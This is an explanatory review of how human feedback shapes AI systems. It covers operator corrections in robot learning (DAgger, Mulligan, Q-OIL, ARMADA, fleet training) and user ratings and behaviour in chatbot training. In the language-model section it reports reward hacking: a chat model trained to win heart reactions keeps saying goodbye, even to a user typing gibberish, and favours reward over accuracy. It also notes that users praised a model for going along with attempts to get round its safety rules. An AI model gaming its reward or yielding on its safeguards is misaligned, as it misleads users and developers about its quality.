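# Human feedback to AI systems during training, testing and use, and its effect on joint human-AI performance

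## What human feedback changes, and what joint performance means

Human feedback to an AI system is any signal from a person about the system's behaviour that someone uses to change the system, how people use it, or the assessment of its quality. People give feedback when they guide a robot's hand, press a thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, reject a diagnosis on a screen or write to the maker about a fault. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, psychology and military equipment testing all study it, often under different names. They all want to know whether the person and the machine do the job better together after the feedback has taken effect.

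In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) work with a robot arm that has to pick up a marker pen and push it into a holder with about a millimetre to spare. An operator sets out the pen and the holder, then watches the arm move under its policy, the rule that chooses its next movement from what it observes. When the pen slips or jams, the operator takes the controls and finishes the job. The computer stores the whole episode and tags each frame to show whether the human or the policy was in control.

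Engineers can retrain the policy on the operator's movements, which changes how the arm grips the pen. The operator may change too. After a dozen slips, an attentive operator has noticed that the arm fails mostly with pens at the far edge of the table, and watches those more closely. This working idea of what the machine does well and where it fails is called a mental model, and it can get better or worse while the software stays the same. The pair can also split the work differently, for example by having the arm carry the pen and the operator always insert it. This split includes who decides when control passes. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) distinguishes human-gated methods, in which the operator decides, from robot-gated ones, in which the robot estimates how unfamiliar or risky its situation is and requests help within a fixed budget of human attention. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a robot that detects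 its own failures, and contrasts it with an earlier system that needed a person to watch full time.

All of these changes lead to fewer dropped pens, so the success rate alone can't distinguish them. If successful insertions rise from 80% to 90% over a month, the policy may have improved, the operator may have become quicker at correcting its errors, or the work may now be divided so that the operator does the hard insertions.

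The operator learns because they can see whether the pen is in the holder. In other work, somebody has to supply that information through outcome feedback, which means telling the person the right answer or actual result after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that people need this feedback to work out how accurate they are, how accurate the AI is, and when to follow their own judgment or the AI's. For example, a doctor who accepts an AI's reading of a scan and never finds out what happened to the patient has little to learn from.

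### The kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice. The person picked one option out of a set, and the pick is evidence of what the person wants because the person could have picked something else. Their model makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

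Here r(c) is how much the person values the robot behaviour that option c corresponds to. The sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the person picks at random. With two options whose values differ by 1, and β = 2, the person picks the better one about 88% of the time. A learning system uses the formula to infer the values from the pick. The weakness is that, for most kinds of feedback, nobody has written down the set of options. A designer who guesses it wrongly will misinterpret a sensible action.

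In a demonstration, a person does the whole task. The person picks one way of doing it from all the possible ways, so a single demonstration rules out many others. But *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of any attempt by the machine, so it contains no information about where the machine fails. An operator can record a hundred flawless insertions without covering the one position in which the arm drops the pen.

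A correction is the action or answer a person substitutes at the point where an AI goes wrong, so human effort goes to the AI's mistakes. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from exhaustive demonstration to targeted intervention. But a correction can leave out how to avoid the mistake. If a robot arm drops a pen and the operator picks it up again, the record shows how to recover from a drop, when it would be more useful to show how to carry the pen without dropping it. Ankile and colleagues deal with this by having the operator put everything back and demonstrate the task from the same starting position.

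The correcting movement is also not always one the robot should copy. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) makes this point about small adjustments that a person adds to a robot's motion, and *ROVE* (2026) treats interventions on humanoid robots as mixed in quality because these robots are hard to steer. Sometimes the person acts on something the robot cannot observe. In a task from *HiL-ResRL* (2026), where the robot pushes a plug into a socket, the operator can see that the plug is not fully in, but the robot's camera may not show it.

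The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, observe that most methods use the corrected motion and ignore the decision to step in, even though that decision shows when the person thought the robot was failing or about to fail. The signal is noisy, because people sometimes correct a robot that was doing fine.

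Ratings and comparisons require less from people. A rating gives one output a mark, and the simplest rating is a label of success or failure. A comparison says which of two outputs is better. Neither provides an output better than the ones being judged, so a model that receives a low mark isn't shown what would have earned a high one, and the winner of a comparison may still be bad. Jeon and colleagues illustrate another limit of comparisons with a robot crossing a room. A person chooses between two routes to the same goal and picks the one that goes around a rug instead of over it. The robot can infer something about rugs from this choice, but not how much the goal matters, since both routes reach it.

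Behavioural feedback is what people do with an output in the course of their own work. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on this kind of feedback. The measures that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues list in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* include whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. This feedback takes no extra effort from the user and is available in enormous quantities, but it doesn't include the reason for the user's behaviour. A programmer may delete good code because the plan has changed, or keep bad code because nobody has run it yet.

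Users' replies in conversation also provide feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts negative reactions to a chatbot into rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without explaining how to fix it, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. Only the third type includes instructions for correcting the answer, and the paper's title describes this kind of feedback as a whole as "noisy".

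Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer. The distinction matters because an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to mean that the user felt strongly, so it deserves a different weight from an answer to a direct question. They also note that silence can count as agreement. It can equally mean that the user was not paying attention, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone.

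An override is a person's decision not to follow an AI recommendation, as when a pharmacist dismisses a warning or a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model scored as a bad risk. It shows that the person disagreed about that case, but not who was right. Often nobody can find out, because the outcome of the rejected option is never observed. Switching a machine off also gives limited information. Jeon and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the person preferred stopping to whatever the machine was about to do, which leaves open what it should have done.

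An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong or looked strange. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force, recommends a repository in which users and supervisors record erroneous, unusual and unexpected behaviour, and regular analysis of the records. Reports can describe events that no tester thought to try, in the setting where they happened. They are a poor guide to how often errors occur, because the number of reports is hard to interpret without the number of uses, and users don't report errors they fail to notice.

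### How a model learns from examples and from a reward

Much of this feedback enters a model by one of two routes. In the first, the model learns from examples, each of which pairs an observation with the action a person took in response. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the recorded action becomes the likely one. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. The procedure copies good and bad actions alike, which makes a recording of a failed attempt useless or harmful, so developers have to choose the examples carefully.

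The other approach trains the model to increase a number called the reward signal. In the pen task, the reward is 1 if the arm completes the task and 0 if it does not. Training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely and other actions less likely, so the model learns from failures as well as successes. However, a single number at the end of a long movement does not show which moment caused a failure. Many methods therefore train a second model, a value function, to estimate at each point how much reward is still to come.

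For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or keeping a kitchen in order, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Developers instead collect people's ratings or comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. Training then raises the predicted reward whether or not it still matches what people want.

### Training, testing and fielding

Feedback is used to change the model during training and to judge it during testing, so testers keep their cases separate from the training data. Once the system is fielded, its intended users rely on it for real work, and giving feedback is at most a secondary task for them. US defence practice roughly follows this order. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a guide to developmental test and evaluation, places developmental testing before operational testing, and operational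 testing before use.

The order of training, testing and use assumes that the system in use is the same one that passed the tests. The National Academies committee thought this staged approach reasonable for software that behaves the same way every time, but unsustainable for systems that contain AI, because developers keep changing the code and small changes can have unexpected effects. It called for user testing before each update, especially when the update changes what users see or how the system behaves towards them. An unchanged model that passed its tests can also start giving wrong outputs because of concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes after training.

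When developers retrain a system in use, one event can be part of training, testing and use at once. A programmer who deletes a suggested line is doing their own work, but the deletion also counts against the current version and helps train the next one. In *Mulligan*, the robot's test episodes join the stored data as soon as they have been scored, so the next test needs new starting positions. Otherwise it would measure performance on cases already used in training.

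How often to update the model is a separate decision. Ankile and colleagues update in rounds, keeping the policy fixed while the operator collects a batch of episodes and retraining it only between rounds. They do this because a physical robot needs stable behaviour and because all the results within a round then come from the same policy. An operator can also learn how a fixed policy behaves. Continuous updating changes the parameters while people are working with the system, so improvements arrive sooner, but a success rate measured over a week is an average over many versions of the model, and what an operator learned about its behaviour early in the week may no longer hold a few days later.

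There is also an argument for speed, because feedback on an old version of a model is a less reliable guide to correcting a new one. Jackson and colleagues release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, partly so that the model in training is the same, or nearly the same, as the model that produced the data. Each version still goes through automatic tests before release, so the process is a very fast sequence of rounds and differs only in degree from retraining a robot once a week.

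### Unassisted performance, joint performance and synergy

To say whether any of this helped, one needs to know how well the AI does when nobody intervenes, which is its unassisted performance, and how well the person and the AI do together, which is their joint performance. The person's score when working alone completes the set. Write A for the AI's score, H for the person's and T for the team's. Synergy is then

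S = T − max(H, A)

that is, the team's score minus the score of whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, set this beside a milder standard, human augmentation, which compares the team with the person only: T − H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gets 80% of cases right, an AI gets 90% right, and the two together get 87%. Synergy is 87 − 90 = −3 points, so on accuracy alone, an employer would do better to let the AI work by itself. An employer who only compared staff with and without the tool would see a 7-point gain and call it a success.

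For example, suppose the AI alone would get 900 of 1,000 cases right. The person corrects 40 of its 100 errors, a recovery rate of 40%, but also overrules it in 70 cases where it was correct. The team then gets 900 + 40 − 70 = 870 cases right. When the AI is stronger than the person, synergy is the share of cases the person corrects minus the share the person spoils, so a decent recovery rate does not guarantee positive synergy.

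Positive synergy is also possible with these accuracies. If the human and the AI make mistakes independently, both are wrong in only 2% of cases (0.2 × 0.1), so a team that always knew whose answer to take would score 98%, for a synergy of +8. Where a team falls between −3 and +8 depends on how well it can tell whose answer to take in each case. Mental models and outcome feedback affect that ability.

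Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone accept that augmentation, rather than synergy, is the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the AI cannot then be used alone. They add that neither the human nor the AI can do some tasks alone. The result also depends on what is scored. An operator working by hand might insert nearly every pen, which leaves the team no room for synergy in the success rate, yet the arm may free the operator for most of the day. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, argue for testing teams against both the human alone and the AI alone. A trial that never runs the AI alone cannot measure synergy. It can also allow masking, in which people repair so many failures that good joint results hide a weak system.

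Studies of accuracy, speed and quality use different units. To combine their results, researchers calculate Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. For synergy, a g of −0.3 means that the human-AI team scored 0.3 standard deviations below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

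## How a machine learns from an operator's corrections

Most robot policies are first trained to copy human demonstrations, and their small errors tend to compound. For example, a skilled operator keeps the pen lined up with the holder, so the recordings contain almost no pens two centimetres to the left. The policy will eventually make a small error that puts the pen there. Because it has no example to copy in that situation, its next movement is more likely to be wrong too, taking it further from anything the operator did.

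The damage grows with the length of the task. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step, measured in situations that the demonstrations cover, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step t also makes the remaining T − t steps wrong. Summed over the task, the error is of order εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT² is 100, equal to the number of steps in the task.

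That figure is an upper bound. If the policy has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and every step after that mistake is wrong, it gets about 37 of its 100 steps wrong on average and has a 63% chance of going wrong at some point. A policy that recovered immediately from every mistake would make about εT = 1 wrong step.

### DAgger and HG-DAgger

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers train a policy on demonstrations and run it. An expert then labels each situation the policy got into with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labelled situations to the original demonstrations, retrain on everything and repeat. After a few rounds, the training data cover the policy's mistakes as well as the expert's demonstrations.

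Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that, under three assumptions, the error then grows with εT, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. The policy must be capable of matching the expert that closely across all the pooled data, the expert must be able to name the right action in any situation the policy reaches, and a single wrong action must take no more than a fixed number of steps to correct. The last condition fails when a pen rolls off the table, and in tasks with many such mistakes the bound rises back towards εT².

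Labelling is also awkward for people, who have to work out what they would have done at each instant while the robot does something else. In 2019 Kelly, Sidrane, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer published HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger). The person watches, takes over when the robot seems to be going wrong, steers it back and lets go. The method adds only the actions the person took while in control to the training data. This is much more natural for the person, and HG-DAgger has become the usual baseline for newer methods. However, the DAgger proof does not directly apply to it, because labels exist only where somebody chose to step in.

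### A modern loop, step by step

HG-DAgger does not specify which episodes the operator should supervise. Ankile and colleagues, who built the pen-inserting robot, found that failures cluster around certain starting positions. In a simulated task of putting a nut on a peg, they ran one policy 50 times from each of 80 starting positions. It succeeded 86% of the time, and a quarter of the positions accounted for 95% of its failures. An operator who supervises episodes from random positions therefore spends most of the time watching the robot succeed. Their method, Mulligan, chooses the starting positions deliberately.

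The operator first records 100 demonstrations from positions spread evenly over the table, and the researchers train a policy on them. They then run the policy without help from 50 positions it has never trained on. These runs give the policy's score for the round and a list of its failures.

The operator supervises the next batch of episodes (50 for the pen and nut tasks, 100 for a cable task) and takes over whenever the robot needs it. Some episodes start from the exact positions where the policy has just failed, with priority for those where it failed earliest in the task. The others start from the positions farthest from any the operator has used before, because known failures don't cover positions nobody has tried. The researchers then retrain the policy on everything collected so far and start the next round.

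Some corrections show only how to recover from a mistake. After one of these, the operator resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task, which Ankile and colleagues call a counterfactual demonstration. The operator skips this step when the correction was only a nudge to a slightly misaligned pen, because the nudge already showed the intended movement.

These extra demonstrations helped most at the start. On the pen task, unassisted success after one round was 38% with them and 14% without. After two rounds, the two versions were nearly equal, at 47% and 48%. On the nut task, the difference was 6 points after one round and 14 after two, and it had mostly disappeared by the third or fourth.

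### Learning from failed attempts

Ankile and colleagues train the policy only on human movements from episodes that ended in success. In simulation, adding the robot's own successful movements to these examples lowered the success rate by about 3 points. They use the rest of the data to train a value function, also called a critic, which learns from every recorded frame, including those from failed episodes.

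The critic estimates Q(s, a), the reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards

r + γV(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, V(s′) is the estimated value of that situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant success count for a little less. Over many passes through the data, value spreads backwards from completed insertions to the movements that led to them. Movements that tend to come before a jam end up with low scores.

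When the robot runs, the policy proposes several possible movements and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q. Failed attempts therefore never become examples to copy, but they help the robot reject bad proposals. The critic added little in the early rounds, when it had seen few of the policy's own attempts. Later it helped mainly with the final insertion, where a small error in position determines whether the attempt succeeds.

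### What the tests measured

Ankile and colleagues tested policies separately from the supervised episodes, with nobody intervening. Operators tend to step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, so they sometimes interrupt episodes that the robot would have completed, and counting every intervention as a failure makes the policy look worse than it is. In the tests, every policy ran from the same starting positions under an anonymous label, and the labels changed from one position to the next. The researchers matched labels to policies only after the session.

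Alternating between the policies also guards the comparison against changes in the room. Ankile and colleagues cite another group's policy that went from 13 successes in 20 attempts to none in 8, with identical starting positions, after an unrelated change to the lab. Their own results come from 2,550 blinded test episodes across the three tasks. The table gives unassisted success in the final round, with each figure based on 50 episodes.

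| Task | HG-DAgger, random starting positions | Chosen positions and counterfactual demonstrations | The same, plus the critic | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen into holder | 42% | 64% | 76% | 34 points |
| Nut onto peg | 62% | 70% | 72% | 10 points |
| Cable into two clips | 18% | 28% | 34% | 16 points |

Of the individual gains, only the 34-point one is clearly too large to be due to chance. The p-values for the nut and the cable are 0.36 and 0.08. The evidence is stronger when the researchers pool all rounds and leave out the critic. Choosing the positions and adding counterfactual demonstrations then brings gains of 11.7, 10.9 and 6.0 points, each unlikely to be due to chance. Each real-robot policy was trained only once, so a lucky run could account for part of the difference, although simulations with five runs per method also show gains.

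Every column of the table includes human corrections, so the gains show the benefit of directing human effort and using failures, but not what corrections add compared with having none. Human effort is also not quite equal across the columns. Each campaign had the same number of episodes, but counterfactual demonstrations are long, and Mulligan's training data contained 19%, 28% and 8% more human-controlled frames on the three tasks. The simulations come closer to isolating the human contribution because they include methods in which the robot improves from its own attempts alone. The best of these performed worse than every method with a human supervisor.

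In the supervised episodes, by contrast, the robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, and no round fell below 90%. The pens therefore still got put away while the robot was being trained. This success rate does not show how well the policy works alone, because a team can score this high even when the robot would fail most of the time without help. The campaign with random starting positions also reached 98%. On the cable task, the operator was still in control for 39% of the frames in Mulligan's last round.

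### Corrections in reinforcement learning

Mulligan's policy still learns by copying, and the critic only chooses among its proposals. In HiL-SERL, published by Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine in 2024, the reward continuously changes the policy itself while the robot practises. The robot's attempts and the operator's corrections go into a shared store as records of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The training program uses these records to update a critic, then makes the policy more likely to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

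In HG-DAgger, a correction is the right answer by definition, but in reinforcement learning it is one more experience whose value depends on the result. The robot can therefore learn to replace an operator's clumsy correction with a neater movement that it finds by itself. Corrections mainly help the robot reach its first successes. When the reward is 0 until the nut is on the peg, a robot that never gets the nut there has no way to tell good movements from bad ones.

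Learning from an operator's corrections works best when the task always starts in nearly the same way. Ankile and colleagues tested HiL-SERL, which uses such corrections, on a simulated task with a nut and a peg. It succeeded 94% of the time when the peg was fixed and the nut started within a strip about 11 centimetres long and half a centimetre wide. When the nut could start anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 centimetres and the peg's position also varied, success dropped to 2%. The same learning algorithm without interventions reached 84% in the first setup and 0% in the second.

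In this simulation, interventions added about 10 points in the easy version and 2 in the hard one. A handful of episodes can cover the easy version's narrow strip, but the hard version, which is wider, keeps presenting positions from which the robot has no example of success. The comparison calls for a little caution because Ankile and colleagues were testing someone else's method against their own. It also covers only one simulated task, and there is no reason to expect the same two numbers on other hardware.

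### When people step in

All these methods depend on how people supervise robots, but much of the field has relied on guesses about this. Experiments with real supervisors are slow, so researchers often train with a simulated one that steps in when the robot's current action is poor and then acts more or less correctly. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared this assumed behaviour with that of eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, over 24 training runs.

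The guess about timing was wrong. At the moments when people took over, the robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best available one, as at other moments. The recent trend was what differed. The researchers measured progress over the last k steps as

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

where V* is the value of a situation according to a well-trained reference policy. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which this value had levelled off or fallen. People were waiting to see whether the robot would get anywhere, and stepped in when it did not. The takeover is therefore a late signal, and the mistake behind it may lie well before the frame in which the operator took the controls.

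The corrections were often poor. They scored below both the reference policy's actions and people's own full demonstrations, and they did not reliably bring the robot closer to success. In the same situations, the robot's final policy usually selected a different action with a higher estimated value. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute much of this to there being several good ways to do a task. For example, a supervisor may pull the gripper round to grasp an object from the left when the policy is heading for a sound grasp from the right.

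That explanation also slightly weakens the finding about quality. The scores come from a reference policy with its own habits, so a good correction in another style could get a low score. The sample of eight people is also small. Still, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a new simulated supervisor that steps in mostly when progress stalls. Unlike the older models of supervision, it produced the same ranking of six learning methods as the real supervisors did.

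### Treating corrections as hints

If corrections are late, uneven and sometimes in a different style, a policy that copies them faithfully will learn their faults too. Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues' proposed learning method, mostly uses corrections to suggest actions for the policy to try. Each action a person takes during an intervention earns a small bonus b on top of the task reward. This makes the policy more likely to try similar actions, and the task reward determines whether they were good. The training objective still includes a term for copying the corrections, with an adjustable weight.

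If the critic learned from a bonus for being rescued, it would treat getting stuck as a good way to earn reward. A critic passes value back from each situation to the actions that led there, so some of the bonus would go to whatever the robot did just before the person stepped in, which was usually getting stuck.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. A task critic ignores the bonus and learns from

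r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's next action. An optimistic critic, the one that guides the policy, learns from

r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

with b set to zero whenever the robot is in control. The optimistic critic takes its estimate of the future from the task critic, which contains no bonuses. A corrective action thus gets its own bonus, and the stall that came before it gets none. The effect also fades without anyone having to switch it off, because bonuses make up a shrinking share of the stored data as interventions become rarer.

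Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. All the methods they compare learn while an operator intervenes, so the difference reflects how each algorithm uses corrections. The comparison does not show how well the robots would have done without corrections.

### Fewer people watching

An operator who has to watch for stalls can look after only one robot, and their attention may lapse during a long shift. *ARMADA* uses a failure detector to do the watching instead. The detector compares the robot's run so far with each expert demonstration, matching whole sequences instead of single frames, and raises an alarm when even the closest demonstration differs too much from the run. It sets the alarm threshold from successful runs. The alarm puts the robot in a queue, and the next free operator takes over.

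By then the mistake may be hard to correct. A mug that misses its hook can land on its side, where even a person steering the arm has trouble picking it up. The robot therefore retraces its movements to an earlier point while someone puts the objects back where they were, and the operator continues from there. This gives the policy an example of hanging a mug properly.

Across four tasks, the detector was right nearly 95% of the time. Over three rounds, ARMADA raised success by 25.9% on average, more than four times the improvement from Sirius, an earlier method with full-time supervision. (The abstract's "4× increase in success rate" refers to this ratio between improvements, not to the success rate itself.) The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 points, against 8.8 for Sirius, although it started higher because rewinding takes work. Since ARMADA differs from Sirius in its detector,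 its rewinding and its training, the overall result does not show which of them caused the larger improvement. A separate test without rewinding produced noticeably smaller gains. Some failures persisted after all the corrections because the robot misjudged the angle of the mug, a perception error that showing it better movements does not fix.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the intervening. Its module adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate and steps in when the shortfall persists, much as Teegavarapu and colleagues found human supervisors do. It then looks up a similar difficulty in a memory of earlier interventions, finds a good situation that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards it. A human takes over only when this is not enough.

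Adding the module to HiL-SERL cut the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% on five real tasks. Average success was 88% with the module and 81% without it. With 20 test episodes per task, that is a difference of 7 successes in 100 attempts, which could easily be chance. The reduction in human control is better supported because it comes from three whole training runs, but the module did not eliminate the need for human input.

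### Learning across a fleet

Robots that share a policy can also share their experience. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks: four restocking jobs in a grocery setting and four long routines such as brewing tea or packing shoes. Each robot sent in its finished episodes, including any stretch in which a person had taken over. A central computer updated the shared policy by reinforcement learning and sent it back to the whole fleet. Four hours of this produced about 60 robot-hours of new data.

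The final policy averaged 95%. This average combines success rates on the grocery tasks with step-by-step scores on the long tasks, where a step that needed a second try could earn half a point. The average on the long tasks alone was 91%.

Before the four hours began, the policy had already trained on about 650 hours of stored data and scored 88%. The rise from 88% to 95% is the best estimate of what learning on the job added, but it came from both the robots' own attempts and human interventions. Wang and colleagues did no run without interventions, so the human share of the 7-point gain is unknown. HG-DAgger, the method they compared with theirs, reached 85% with about the same amount of new data and human help during the run. The 10-point difference therefore reflects the learning method and the stored data, not human input during the run. Wang and colleagues' stored data included failed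 runs and 188 hours in which people had deliberately explored ways for the robots to go wrong.

Human takeovers also complicated the value estimates. In the first stage of training on the long tasks, the critic's estimates were based on the next ten blocks of movement. Once the robots were at work, using only the next block gave better results. Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer stretches too often began under robot control and ended under human control, so the estimate no longer described what any single policy would achieve.

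*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) separates the stages more cleanly. It reports on policies for five tasks, trained first on demonstrations, then on corrections gathered with HG-DAgger from many robots at once, and finally without new human movements. In this last stage, operators only marked each episode as a success or failure and reset the scene. Average unassisted success rose from 36.3% after the demonstrations to 81.0% after the corrections and 97.3% after the last stage, measured over 120 trials per task on two robots that were not used in training. The fleet of 96 robots worked on only one task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, where the last stage raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. The other tasks used 16 or 32 robots.

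In the final stage, the policy learns to copy the robots' own successful runs. The system takes up to three seconds of a failed run, ending shortly before the episode stopped, searches the successful runs for similar moments, and trains on those moments more often. In a test with 16 robots on the phone-packing task, this method gave a success rate of 86.7%. Copying successes without this selection gave 64.2%, which was lower than the policy's success rate before this stage.

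The last 16.3 points therefore came without new demonstrations or corrections, but they still depended on human feedback, because the method needs people's success labels to sort its data. The stage also began with a policy that had learned from human movements to succeed four times out of five. Nobody tested the stage on the much weaker policy trained only on demonstrations.

The rise from 36.3% to 81.0% is harder to attribute because the correction stage added both human actions and more data from more robots, and no comparison run added the extra data alone. However, with larger fleets the gains from HG-DAgger levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third, possibly because the operators could not keep up. Two other methods continued from the same 81% policies with further human corrections and averaged about 85% and 86%. These scores were lower than the final stage's, but they are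 weak evidence against corrections because the two methods used different learning algorithms and one ran on a single robot. A fair test would have given HG-DAgger the same additional robot time as the final stage.

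## How language models learn from users' ratings and behaviour

Most chatbot users react to the answer they get and never write a better one, whereas an operator who takes over a robot arm shows it a better movement. Developers have to turn users' reactions into a reward signal, and they usually start with comparisons between answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

A rater reads two answers to the same request, A and B, and picks the better one. A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

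P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the earlier formula for choices, with two options and β = 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater picked. If the model scored the rejected answer one point higher, P is 27% and the penalty is 1.31, compared with 0.31 if it scored the chosen answer one point higher. Over thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect what raters tend to prefer.

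Only the difference between two scores for the same request is meaningful, so scores for different requests are hard to compare. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta looked for difficult prompts by choosing those whose answers had low average scores. But longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, and prompts for role-play and romance came up four times as often as they should have. Choosing prompts whose answers varied widely in score worked better.

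The chat model then trains to raise its score from the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here x is the request and y is the answer. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers, so its scores for very different ones are unreliable.

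Training that pushes too hard on the reward can reduce how much people use a model, as happened with the twelfth version of Meta's model. Nie and colleagues check how often the reward model scores a new version's answers higher than the old version's. For successful versions, the figure was typically 50–65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% on conversations from the public but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In the A/B test that followed, which assigned users at random to the new or the old model, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a figure above 65% as a warning, although that threshold is based on one clear failure among eight public releases.

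### Paid raters and ordinary users

Companies train their paid raters and give them written guidelines, but the raters still disagree. Nie and colleagues had three people judge the same pairs of answers. A reward model trained on these judgments matched a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, compared with 59% for an untrained one. On the pairs where all three raters agreed, the figures were 71% and 67%, so disagreement among raters had hidden most of the improvement. Disagreement affected training much less. A model trained on single, conflicting judgments did as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs.

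Reward models also go out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch, but only 56–58% in the next three batches.

Another limitation of paid raters is that they don't need the answers they rate. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that raters' priorities can differ from those of the people who use a product. They trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, and added its score to the training reward for a new chat model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and predicted hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

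In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the lower weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and the higher weight raised it by 28%. About 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. A reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons scored the lower-weight version 4% lower on helpfulness and the higher-weight version 16% lower.

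Han and colleagues found that people who gave a chatbot more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. But people who enjoy a chatbot will both give hearts and come back, so the correlation does not show that training for hearts helps anyone. After training for hearts, the model's tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In some chats, the version with the higher weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

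This is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so that part of the reward did not favour accuracy.

### Behaviour and silence

A heart is at least a deliberate rating. Copying an answer or continuing a chat is behaviour, and it has to be interpreted. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether users like an answer from whether they do anything that shows it:

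P(copy) = P(like) × P(copy, given that they like it)

In a hypothetical example, users like 60% of a chatbot's code answers and copy half of the ones they like. They like 90% of its casual replies but copy only 1% of the ones they like. The copy rates are then 30% for code answers and 0.9% for casual replies. A reward model trained on data that labels uncopied answers as "not liked" would strongly favour code answers, even though users like the casual replies more often.

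Nie and colleagues found similar problems when they trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes. Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a good one, because they wait for the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured wordy answers over questions. Thumbs-up reactions also cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments. Some topics get far more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict reactions fairly well from the topic, regardless of the answer's quality.

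For these reasons the team used the predictions to help rank several candidate answers, rather than as a direct reward. The chat model then learned to copy the best candidates. Paid raters' preferences remained the main reward.

### What users write back

Written complaints contain more information than a click, but researchers disagree about how useful they are for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, the 2025 paper that called this feedback noisy, tested its value for training. A stronger model rewrote answers that users had criticised, either from scratch or with the user's complaint in view, and the researchers trained smaller models on the rewrites. The results were mixed. With one set of chats, a small model called Vicuna scored 6.68 on a benchmark of short questions when the rewrites used the complaints, and 6.53 when they did not. On a benchmark of longer, harder questions,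 it scored 24.5 with the complaints and 28.7 without them, compared with 26.0 before any of this training.

Praise was unreliable as well. In one of the two chat collections, users gave much of their praise when the model went along with their attempts to get round its safety rules.

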